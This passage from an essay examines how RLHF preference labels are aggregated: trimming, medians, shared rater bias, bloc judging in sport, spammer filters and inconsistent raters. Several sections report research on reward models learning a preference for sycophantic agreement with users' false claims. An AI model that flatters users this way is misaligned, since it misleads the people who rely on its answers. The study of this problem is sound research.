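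But ordinary methods can also do very badly. The paper also proves that one strategic rater can ruin the result of an existing method by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. Many researchers therefore settle for a weaker guarantee. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), for example, only limits how much a group can gain by misreporting.

Strategyproofness is a different goal from removing favouritism. The main example of a strategyproof rule in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Nobody has a reason to lie under this rule, but if a fifth of the raters sincerely favour their own group, those raters decide the outcome a fifth of the time.

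### When raters want influence

Moulin's theorem assumes that people care about the result. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) instead assumes that raters want as much influence as possible over many rounds of training. Under that assumption, the median no longer ensures honest reports. The system uses only the middle report, so every rater tries to give it. In equilibrium they all report the same number, which can be any number, whatever they believe.

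Hao and Duan's alternative is to adjust each rater's weight after every round. Raters report the probability that response A is better, and the system later observes which response customers actually preferred:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The constant α controls how quickly the weights change. Raters minimise their expected squared error by reporting what they believe. For example, a rater who believes that A has a 70% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50% and 0.30 from reporting 100%. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, the system's performance approached that of the most accurate rater.

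Hao and Duan's solution needs an outcome to check the reports against, but developers often collect preference labels because they don't have one. It also treats customers' preferences as the truth, so it would give more weight to a rater who shares the customers' favouritism.

### What paid raters know and want

Most of these models assume that raters care more about the outcome than paid workers probably do. A contractor who labels several hundred pairs a week may never find out which model used the labels. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that raters mainly want to save effort. In its model, a rater judges some share of the pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. The developer then has to detect carelessness and pay raters enough to be careful.

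Raters may not know about the trimming. A ski judge sees within minutes that a score has been dropped, but a developer can filter labels months after the raters have finished. If nobody tells the raters, trimming can't change their behaviour, and its only benefit comes from removing the extreme scores, which does very little against mild favouritism.

Telling raters about the rule would probably have little effect on those who only want to finish quickly, unless the rule also affected their pay. A volunteer or activist who wants the model to speak well of a particular group might switch from extreme scores, which the filter drops, to moderate ones that it keeps. The freeski result gives some reason to hope that such raters would become fairer instead, but it comes from professionals with reputations to protect, and most raters work anonymously.

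Pay gives developers more control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes output-agreement schemes, in which payment depends on whether people's answers match. Suppose a rater earns a 10-cent bonus for choosing the same response as a random colleague. If 30% of colleagues prefer the in-group response, a partisan who picks it loses an average of 4 cents, because the chance of a match drops from 70% to 30%. The average loss is 1 cent if 45% prefer it, and nothing if colleagues are evenly split. The bonus therefore discourages favouritism when the in-group response is clearly worse, but has almost no effect on close pairs, where a partisan vote is most likely to decide the label.

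Paying raters to agree with an expert has the same weakness on pairs that the expert finds close. It also takes a lot of checking. Liu and colleagues estimate that on three of the four preference datasets they examined, a developer would need to check 100 to 500 labels per rater to reliably tell careful work from careless work. They recommend instead giving raters some pairs twice and paying them for matching answers. That would encourage care, but it would also reward partisans who consistently favour their own group.

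A bonus for staying close to the panel could also make labels on a graded scale less informative. A rater who is unsure what the others will say is safest choosing "slightly better" or "slightly worse", even when one response is much better. The extreme scores would then disappear before anyone trimmed them, along with the information about which differences are large.

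## What happens when most raters share the bias?

Trimming relies on the raters in the middle of the panel being fair. If most raters favour the same group, those in the middle do too, and trimming starts to discard the fairer scores.

Suppose every rater adds the same premium b to a response. The scores keep their order, so the rule drops the same raters as before, and each remaining score is higher by b:

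trimmed mean with the premium = trimmed mean without it + b

No amount of trimming, even taking the median, removes a bias that all raters share equally. If five raters who would have given 6, 6.5, 7, 7 and 7.5 each add a point, the plain mean, the Olympic mean and the median all rise by one point. The spread of scores stays the same, so checking for outliers won't reveal the bias.

Now suppose that only k of the n raters are biased, but strongly enough that their scores are all higher than everyone else's. Trimming deletes g inflated scores from the top and g honest scores from the bottom. (Both camps need at least g members.) The biased raters' share of the result changes from k/n to (k − g)/(n − 2g), the same formula as for trimmed votes, and the change is:

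change in weight = g × (2k − n) / (n × (n − 2g))

Trimming increases the biased raters' weight if they are a majority and reduces it if they are a minority. The direction of the change depends only on the sign of 2k − n, where k is the number of biased raters and n is the total number of raters.

Five raters, the first three of whom share the bias, might give preference strengths of +2, +2, +3, -1 and -2, where positive numbers indicate a preference for the in-group response.

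| Rule | Ratings that count | Weight of the biased raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | all five | 60% | 0.80 |
| Olympic mean | -1, 2, 2 | 67% | 1.00 |
| Median | 2 | 100% | 2.00 |
| Mean of the three closest | 2, 2, 3 | 100% | 2.33 |

The two unbiased raters average -1.5, so if they are right, every rule picks the wrong response. The plain mean has the smallest error. The three-closest rule worked well on a panel of five, where it removed two strong partisans, but here it removes both unbiased raters. After rounding, it records a preference of 2, while the plain mean records 1.

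In a large pool, the median has a similar turning point. The figures below assume normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and a bias of 5σ.

| Share of the pool with the bias | Rise in the mean (in σ) | Rise in the median (in σ) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| 40% | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 4.03 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.68 |

When most raters share a mild bias, the choice of rule hardly matters. If 60% of the pool adds 0.64σ, the mean rises by 0.384σ and the median by 0.386σ. Trimming barely worsens the bias in this case, just as it barely reduced a mild bias held by a minority.

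### Two explanations for the same labels

A developer might hope that a cleverer method could find the shared bias in the labels and subtract it. Without further assumptions, no method can. Here are two explanations of why raters prefer response A to response B, using the Bradley–Terry model:

| | Quality of A | Quality of B | Bias of every rater towards A | Chance that a rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
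| A is better | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 69% |
| B is better, but raters favour A | 0 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 69% |

Both explanations predict that 69% of labels will favour A, regardless of the number of raters or labels. More data would make the estimate of that share more precise but would not help show which explanation is correct.

Real raters differ from one another, and their disagreements might seem to give the bias away. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that disagreement isn't enough. They study Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers rate fact-checking notes that other users have written. The system tries to separate a note's quality from its political appeal, using roughly this model:

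rating = quality of the note + (leaning of the rater × leaning of the note)

Write q for quality, u for the rater's leaning and v for the note's leaning. Now lower every rater's leaning by some number γ, and raise every note's quality by γ times its leaning. The ratings don't change:

(q + γv) + (u − γ)v = q + uv

In their example, note A leans left (v = -1), note B leans right (v = 1), and three people rate both. Setting γ = 1 turns the first account below into the second.

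| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A | 0.8 | -0.2 |
| Quality of B | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Leanings of the three raters | -0.5, 0, 2 | -1.5, -1, 1 |
| Their ratings of A | 1.3, 0.8, -1.2 | 1.3, 0.8, -1.2 |
| Their ratings of B | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 |

In the first account, the second rater is neutral and A is the better note, while in the second account, no rater is neutral and B is much better. Pairwise votes wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because under Bradley–Terry the chance of choosing A depends on the difference between a rater's two scores, and those differences are the same in both. Gamba and colleagues show that for any two notes with different leanings, some value of γ reverses their order without changing any ratings. A method that uses only ratings therefore has to assume, explicitly or implicitly, which leaning counts as neutral.

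In the same model, ignoring noise, the trimmed mean of a note's ratings equals the note's quality plus its leaning times the trimmed mean of the raters' leanings. Using the plain mean therefore assumes that the average rater is neutral, while using the median assumes that the middle rater is. In the example, the plain mean puts B ahead by 1.1 to 0.3, and the median puts A ahead by 0.8 to 0.6. The median ranks the notes correctly if the first account is true, but not if the second is.

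The algorithm behind Community Notes is more sophisticated than a trimmed mean, since it selects notes that people with opposing views rate highly. But Gamba and colleagues prove that its standard form places the neutral point at a fixed fraction of the average rater's leaning. It recovers the true quality only if the average rater is neutral and quality is unrelated to leaning.

Other models of crowd labelling have a similar ambiguity. If a model allows raters to be worse than chance, it can often fit the same labels equally well by swapping "right" and "wrong" and treating the good raters as the bad ones. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) resolves this with a constraint that excludes adversarial raters. This assumption is reasonable for careless workers, but it would rule out the possibility that a developer worried about shared favouritism wants to check.

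### Guarantees that need an honest majority

Ranking methods designed to withstand attack have the same limit. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) divide voters into good ones, who compare items according to a Bradley–Terry model, and "Byzantine" ones, who can collude and vote however they like. Their algorithm asks each voter to compare one item with several others, then looks for voters whose answers, taken together, are far from the median voter's. It removes these voters if there are too many to be explained by chance. The error provably shrinks towards zero as the numbers of items and comparisons grow, provided the share of Byzantine voters stays below half by some fixed margin.

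When half or more of the voters are biased, no algorithm can work for every possible set of true scores. Suppose half the voters follow one set of scores and half follow another. Either half could be the biased one. The votes look the same in both cases, so any algorithm must treat them the same way. If the two sets of scores are far apart, no single answer can be close to both.

The algorithm is useful below that limit. In simulations with 200 items, a standard ranking method produced an order almost unrelated to the true one when about 30% of voters reversed their preferences. The new algorithm's errors were only about half as large as the standard method's, even under the attack that hurt it most. (The researchers had to loosen its removal threshold for these tests. With the threshold from the proof, it would remove nobody unless there were more than 10²¹ items.)

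However, the proof requires only that the good voters are the majority and vote according to one Bradley–Terry model, not that they are fair. If 60% of raters follow a model whose scores favour their own group, the same theorem guarantees that the algorithm will recover those biased scores, treating the other 40% as attackers, and a more robust algorithm would do this more reliably.

Some guarantees require much more than a bare majority of honest raters. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, estimate a central ranking from many people's full rankings, and their guarantee covers collusion by at most a tenth of the voters.

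### Why more raters from the same pool don't help

A larger panel is more likely to resemble the pool. The table shows how often most raters on a randomly drawn panel favour a group.

| Share of the pool that favours the group | Panel of 5 | Panel of 9 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 27% | 2% |
| 60% | 68% | 73% | 98% |

This is the Condorcet jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority voting. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right if each juror is more likely than not to be right, and more likely to be wrong if each is more likely than not to be wrong. Paying for 101 raters instead of five therefore improves the result in the first row of the table but makes it worse in the second.

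Larger panels can also create false confidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, study what happens when a developer asks more people or AI systems to check a label. Suppose the developer starts with even odds that the label is right and believes that the checkers are independent and each correct 80% of the time. Each approval multiplies the odds by four, so after three approvals the developer is 98.5% confident. But if all the checkers share a bias that would make them approve the label whether or not it is right, the approvals carry no information and the odds are still even. Yang and colleagues prove that when checkers share a bias, methods that assume independence can assign a wrong label a probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

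Raters needn't belong to the same group to lean the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that common working conditions could have this effect. Their hypothesis is that raters under sustained strain, for instance after hours of distressing material, come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such a response. The response's share of all labels then rises by:

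0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

This formula doesn't include the number of raters. Moving from 50% to 53% raises the reward gap by 0.12. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, that increase would multiply the odds of the response by about 3.3.

A separate problem is that raters who resemble each other provide less information than their number suggests. If 1,000 raters work in five teams of 200, and the correlation between teammates' judgements is 0.1, their average is only as precise as that of about 48 independent raters:

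1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) = 48

This affects precision but leaves the three-point shift unchanged. A developer can fix low precision by hiring more independent teams, but the shift will remain if those teams work under the same strain.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, and most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators. So there is reason to check rating data for the effect, but not yet much reason to believe it is large.

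### How common are shared biases?

Many rater pools draw so heavily on one ethnic group or a few countries that most of their raters could share a bias. In PRISM, 68.5% of raters are White, according to *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), which compares eight datasets. PRISM's raters live in 34 countries, but those for DICES-990 and DIVE live in only two. The 550 raters in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) were mostly in the US and the UK because that was where raters were available. Petrova and colleagues set out to sample representatively, but they too recruited only in the US and the UK.

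A pool of raters can be balanced by gender but not by nationality. In seven of the eight datasets, men and women each make up roughly half of the raters. If both favoured their own gender equally, their biases would largely cancel in the plain mean. But if most of the same raters were American and favoured the US, their biases would not cancel in this way on a question about the US.

These figures show who could share a bias but don't measure whether they do. Nobody seems to have measured how much a mostly American pool, for example, favours responses that flatter America. The available measurements cover other features that might appeal to most raters, such as length, formatting and agreement with the user.

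Raters' preference for longer responses can be small. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards longer responses, and a warning against treating all of that skew as an error. Two methods that weakened the link between length and reward made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer.

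*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined a sample of training data in which people chose between two responses. When only one response had a structured format such as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon. But responses with lists may also be better organised or more complete. The paper also tested responses rewritten to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest similar. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, and they picked the more sycophantic version about half the time. Some of what looks like a shared bias in preference data is therefore probably a preference for other qualities that tend to accompany the feature.

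Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured agreement in the most detail, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how far each response agreed with a claim the user had made, and compared preferred responses with rejected ones. The model's grades matched the majority of three human graders on 92% of 299 test items.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less | Gap |
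|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The overall gaps are modest, and some of the agreement was justified because the user was right. The datasets differed most on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreeing is a mistake: the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and -2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who choose to use the site, while Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. A preference for agreement evidently isn't a fixed property of human raters, though Community Alignment's lower figure might reflect the raters, the instructions or the responses, because all three differed.

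A developer can't tell from any of these gaps how many raters share the preference. A gap of 10 points could come from nearly everyone leaning slightly towards agreement, or from a minority who lean heavily. Trimming does little in the first case. It might help in the second if the raters gave graded scores and the developer had several scores per item. To tell the cases apart, the developer would need to know which rater gave which label.

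Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when a preference for agreement changes a model's behaviour. With light training, the model becomes more sycophantic if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than corrective ones on prompts where the user is wrong. With heavier training, the highest-scoring responses matter more than the average, so a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can make the model more sycophantic even if the average favours correction. The effect is small when the starting model almost never agrees with the error, because there is little for training to amplify. In their experiments, rewards favoured agreement for a substantial share of prompts.

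### Blocs of judges

Sport offers clearer cases of several judges sharing a bias. During the Cold War, Olympic skating judges from one military alliance tended to mark down skaters from the other, according to UC Davis' *Politics Bias Olympic Figure Skating Scores*. The researchers found little evidence of this after the Soviet Union broke up, although judges continued to favour their own countries. Judges with the same loyalties could have produced the Cold War pattern independently, without conspiring.

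Zitzewitz recounts an allegation that five of the nine judges in the pairs event at the 2002 Winter Olympics agreed beforehand to rank a Russian pair first, although the general consensus was that a Canadian pair skated better. Figure skating at the time used a majority rule based on the judges' rankings, so five first-place rankings were enough to win even if the other four judges ranked the pair last. The French judge at first spoke of pressure to trade a vote for the Russian pair for a Russian vote in ice dancing, then recanted.

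The median of nine judges' marks can withstand four corrupt judges, but the alleged bloc on the Olympic panel had five. The panel was already using rankings, which Sorensen (2003, *Math Horizons*) described as the defence against blocs, warning that a bloc can easily sway means and trimmed means. Ranking stops a small bloc from gaining influence through extreme marks, but it gives a majority bloc complete control.

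Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, suggests that heavy trimming may even make vote trading easier. One plausible reason is that it makes allies more valuable. A judge who inflates a mark alone gains little because trimming discards the mark, but five judges who inflate together keep most of their influence.

Ski jumping judges, by contrast, seemed to correct for a colleague's favouritism. Zitzewitz (2014) reports in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* that they also favoured compatriots, but the other four judges on the panel lowered their scores slightly, leaving the jumper no better off. Trimming can interfere with this correction. Suppose a performance deserves an 8, the compatriot gives a 9, and the other four compensate by giving 7.75. The plain mean is exactly 8. The Olympic mean drops the 9 and one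 7.75, leaving 7.75, so the athlete loses a quarter of a point for having a compatriot on the panel.

Ski jumping judges probably no longer compensate for a colleague's favouritism, if they ever reliably did. In *Nationalistic bias among international experts*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2022) examined competitions from 2010/11 to 2016/17 and again found that judges favoured compatriots, but the other judges did not score those jumpers significantly differently. Developers shouldn't count on fair raters to offset biased ones, especially as most raters never see each other's scores.

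Blocs are also hard to measure, because the usual test compares a partisan's score with those of the rest of the panel. Suppose that on a panel of nine, a judge adds 1.0 to a compatriot's score and the other eight each add 0.3 as a favour. The judge appears to have a premium of only 0.7, which would raise the plain mean by 0.08. The true increase is:

(1.0 + 8 × 0.3) / 9 = 0.38

About 71% of that increase comes from the other judges, close to the share Zitzewitz estimated for skating before 2002. Zitzewitz could detect the other judges' contribution only by comparing the same skaters' scores on panels with and without a compatriot. A developer who measures favouritism by comparing raters within a panel will underestimate it, because the comparison misses any favouritism the raters share, and will find none if they all share it equally.

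### When is a majority preference a bias?

A serious objection to treating a majority preference as a bias is that RLHF is supposed to teach a model what people prefer, so if most raters prefer a response, perhaps the model should too. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives the example of liberals and conservatives who judge the tone of political writing by consistent but different standards. It treats labels as the judgements of a particular community instead of neutral measurements. On this view, raters who like long answers, or answers that praise their country, have reported their tastes accurately.

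The labels alone can't establish whether the majority's preference is a bias, because they would fit equally well if it weren't. Calling it a bias requires a standard from outside the labels, and the right standard depends on what kind of bias is alleged.

Factual claims can be judged against the evidence. A response that credits the raters' country with an invention made elsewhere is wrong, however many raters prefer it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this kind of standard when they count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim calls for correction or qualification. They keep separate categories for religious claims and personal experiences, which evidence can't settle.

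If the complaint is that the raters don't represent the people who will use the model, the standard is the preference of those users. Suppose 80% of raters but only 20% of users belong to a group. Members choose the in-group response 70% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time:

share among raters = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64

share among users = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.46

If most raters prefer the in-group response but users as a whole prefer the alternative, the labels are a biased estimate of what users want, even if every rater's taste is legitimate. Trimming extreme scores wouldn't correct this, because the raters don't represent the users. If they did, this bias would disappear, though the labels might still be factually wrong.

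Unfairness is hardest to judge in matters of taste, such as whether an answer praises the raters' national cooking too warmly. No fact settles the question, and the users may share the raters' loyalty. One possible standard is impartiality, under which the raters should like equally warm praise of another country's cooking just as much. Another is the judgement of people with no tie to the country, which is how we defined quality in the case of a single partisan rater, though these people may know less about the food. Gamba and colleagues call the choice of a neutral point a normative decision. A developer who trims makes that decision by default, in favour of whoever is in the middle of the panel.

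## Whose judgements does trimming throw away?

A rater may give an extreme score out of carelessness or favouritism, but also because they hold a value that few other raters share or know something the others don't. A trimming rule uses only a score's position relative to the rest, so it treats all these cases alike.

### One low score, four explanations

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke, and it writes two responses, one joking about deaf people and the other about the weather. Four hearing raters give the joke about deaf people 6, 6.5, 7 and 7.5 out of ten, while the fifth rater, who is deaf, gives it a 2. All five give the weather joke a 6.

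Under the plain mean, the joke about deaf people scores 5.8 and loses. The Olympic mean drops the 2 and the 7.5, which raises the joke's score to 6.5, so it wins. The label flips because the rule removes the score from the only rater the joke was about. The strength of that rater's objection makes no difference, since a 5 would have produced the same 6.5.

Whether trimming improved the label depends on why the rater gave a 2.

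| Reason for the 2 | What would reveal it | Should the 2 count? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness: the rater misread the scale | The rater gives a different score when asked again | No |
| Favouritism: the rater objects only because the joke is about deaf people | The rater gives a similar joke about blind people a 7 | Less, if at all |
| Minority value: the rater objects to any joke that mocks a disability | The rater also gives the joke about blind people a 2 | Yes, as one person's honest view |
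| Knowledge: the rater recognises the punchline as an old insult | The other raters lower their scores after hearing an explanation | Yes, perhaps more than the other scores |

If the 2 was a slip by someone who meant to give a 7, the mean should have been 6.8, and trimming brought the result much closer to that. But the five scores are the same in every row, so a developer can't use them to work out which row applies. The hate-speech evidence is ambiguous in the same way, because people who see more hate in posts about their own group may be partisan or may understand the insults better.

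Trimming is especially likely to discard the judgements of small groups because their members rarely share a panel. If a group makes up 10% of the pool, 41% of random five-person panels include at least one member, and four fifths of those panels include only one. If members always score a response lower than everyone else does, they get 10% of the weight on average under the plain mean but only 3% under the Olympic mean. Trimming is meant to reduce the weight of partisan groups, and it would reduce the weight of one this size by the same amount.

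### How often is disagreement a mistake?

Trimming would be easier to defend if most disagreement came from mistakes. *Diverging Preferences*, the 2024 study of how reward models handle disputed pairs, also looked at why raters disagree. It used the individual labels from the datasets MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, including those its makers had filtered out for high disagreement).

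The researchers counted a pair as disputed if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Raters disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who thought it was significantly better.

They then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely reasons. A pair could have more than one.

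| Likely source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The paper concludes that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not rater error. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the categories describe the responses instead of the raters, and none covers a rater who clicked without reading. If such a rater votes for the worse response and it happens to be longer, the pair looks like a disagreement about length. The table shows that most disputed pairs offered reasonable grounds for disagreement, but raters may not have disagreed for those reasons.

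The last row covers false claims and broken text in the responses. Some raters miss these errors or think they matter less, so the outlier on a panel may be the only rater who noticed them.

The researchers also measured how poorly reward models recognise disputed pairs, which should have a smaller gap between the two scores. Their measure was roughly the probability that a strongly disputed pair has a smaller gap than another pair, so 0.5 is chance level. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, and those trained on every rater's label scored 0.438 and 0.489.

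Part of the problem is that a Bradley–Terry model gives each response only one score. Even a perfect one would show no gap between two responses, whether raters were split into strongly opposed groups or didn't care which was better. The researchers got better results, 0.615 and 0.582, from a reward model that predicts both an average score and a spread for each response. It identified the preferred response about as accurately as the ordinary models did. A developer who wants to preserve disagreement therefore needs both labels that record it and a model that can represent it.

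### Dissenters and spammers

Some raters are careless, and a developer who keeps every label keeps theirs. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied two datasets that still included raters whom the original researchers had marked as spammers. These were 19 of the 123 people who labelled harmful language, and 40 of the 207 who answered a survey about crowdwork. They considered 22 datasets, but most lacked usable records of which raters were spammers.

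Fleisig and colleagues tried three common ways of ranking raters by reliability. The first was average agreement with each of the other raters. The second, CrowdTruth, also uses agreement but penalises a rater less for disagreeing on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, is a statistical model that assumes every item has one correct label and estimates how often each rater is trying to give it. They removed the lowest-ranked raters, a few more at a time, and checked how many raters each method had classified correctly.

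On the survey data, no method classified raters more accurately than removing nobody. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing an honest rater takes one away, which implies that at least half of the raters removed at every cut-off were honest. On the harmful-language data, MACE and average agreement beat removing nobody, and did best when they removed only 2% to 4% of raters. When more than about 5% of raters were removed, the average labels in both datasets moved away from those of the honest raters.

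The filters did badly because they were designed to catch the wrong behaviour. Most spammers gave labels similar to everyone else's, and the few who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of answering at random. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with the panel more often than an honest dissenter does. Fleisig and colleagues suggest also using evidence that doesn't depend on agreement, such as test questions with known answers and the time a rater spends on each item.

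Their results don't show which demographic groups the filters removed, and many datasets lack the information needed to tell. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) reviews datasets in which people judged arguments. The makers of three datasets excluded raters for being inconsistent with their colleagues, but only eight of the crowdsourced datasets report any demographic details. The developers of another filter warned in *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) that such rules should not end up removing particular groups. One remedy they suggest is to discard a weighted share of each group's data.

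A simulation in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives some idea of the danger. It used 150 artificial raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and gave each of 500 items five labels. The more items the two groups held opposite views on, the less accurately majority voting and MACE recovered the minority's views. This is almost inevitable when a method produces one label for both groups.

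MACE's estimates of how careful each rater was had a correlation of only 0.58 with how careful the raters actually were, apparently because it counted some of the disagreement between groups as carelessness. The researchers' own method, NUTMEG, reached 0.81 by allowing each group to have its own correct label.

NUTMEG requires each rater's group as input, and it performs poorly with small groups. With five labels per item, it recovered 92% of the views of a group that made up 30% of the raters. For a group that made up 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well.

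Ivey and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence for removing noise. They trained text classifiers on real ratings of politeness and tested how well they predicted the spread of labels from new raters. Classifiers trained on majority or MACE labels generally did better than one trained on every individual label, and training on NUTMEG labels worked better still. The differences were not significant for ratings of offensiveness.

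This test may understate the benefit of filtering, because the ratings came from POPQUORN, a dataset that had already been filtered once. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) reports that POPQUORN's creators removed raters with especially low MACE scores. They had collected the data to study how raters' backgrounds affect their judgements, so the filter may have removed some of the differences they were looking for.

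### Comparing raters with themselves

Asking raters the same question twice tests whether they are consistent, not whether they agree with the panel. The deaf rater who gave the joke a 2 fails the comparison with the panel but passes this test by giving it a 2 again.

| Type of rater | Far from the panel? | Contradicts earlier answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Often | Often |
| Always picks the most common answer | Rarely | No |
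| Mildly favours one group | Rarely | Rarely |
| Holds a minority value | Often | Rarely |
| Knows something the others don't | Often | Rarely |

A repeat test therefore spares dissenters and experts, but it also spares partisans and the laziest kind of spammer.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often contradict themselves. In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 0 to 100, another person gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request in different words. The median PluriHarms rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 37% of similar prompts, so a few bad raters can't explain the inconsistency.

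They then tested what happens to harm labels when a developer keeps only the more consistent raters. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance across random sets of the rater's scores

They split the raters at the median of this ratio and repeatedly drew panels of five from the whole pool and from each half. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50.

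Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results list 17 flipped labels when only the consistent half of the raters votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. The 18.6% may combine the two, in which case the filter flips about 11%. They don't compare these figures with results from a random half of the raters, which would presumably flip some close cases too.

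The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points. So even a filter that never compares raters with one another can favour one side of a dispute, here the side that sees more harm.

Some of this difference may come from the ratio itself, because prompts in the same theme are not equally harmful. Suppose a strict rater gives five prompts about violence scores of 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, while a more permissive rater gives them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both rank the prompts identically and neither is inconsistent, but the permissive rater's variance is 16 times as large. Dividing by the variance of random sets corrects for how widely each rater's scores vary overall, but not for strict raters' scores bunching near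 the top of the scale in the most harmful themes. Asking each rater the same question more than once would avoid this problem.

Demographics hardly predicted inconsistency. In a regression on 97 raters, no coefficient for race, gender, age, education or politics exceeded 0.05, on a scale where 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within themes as across random prompts. The sample is too small to rule out modest differences, but the result suggests that this filter would not have removed many more people from one demographic group than from another, even though it removed the more permissive raters.

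### Training on disagreement

In another of their training experiments, Ali and colleagues tested whether discarding minority ratings changes the resulting model. Their 1,761 chatbot responses averaged 3.1 toxicity ratings each, and raters disagreed on about 85% of them. The researchers prepared the ratings in five ways, trained the same seven models on each version, and compared the toxicity of the models' answers before and after training.

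| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | -24.2 |
| Average rating, rounded | -22.9 |
| Majority rating | -15.8 |
| One rating per response | -14.6 |
| Unanimous responses only | -3.9 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using the majority rating did. Some of that advantage probably comes from having more data, with several ratings per response instead of one. The unanimity rule did worst partly because it kept only about 15% of the responses.

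The average and the majority rating each summarise a response in one number, so the 7.1-point gap between them is harder to explain by the amount of data. This comparison is also the closest of these to a test of trimming, because the Olympic mean of a panel of three keeps only the middle rating, which is the majority rating whenever two raters agree. The gap therefore suggests that trimming small panels could discard useful warnings about toxicity.

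However, lower toxicity does not show that the model more accurately reflects what people think. If the raters who saw the most toxicity were usually outnumbered, including them would make the model more cautious whether or not they were right. The experiment also did not measure favouritism, and a rater who exaggerates the toxicity of jokes about one group would likewise make the model more cautious.

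### When the biased rater knows more

A rater's tie to a group can be a source of both bias and knowledge. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, the economist Danielle Li (2017) studied the committees of scientists that score grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li found that reviewers were more biased about projects in their own area but also better informed about them. Overall, the benefits of their expertise were at least as large as the harm from their bias.

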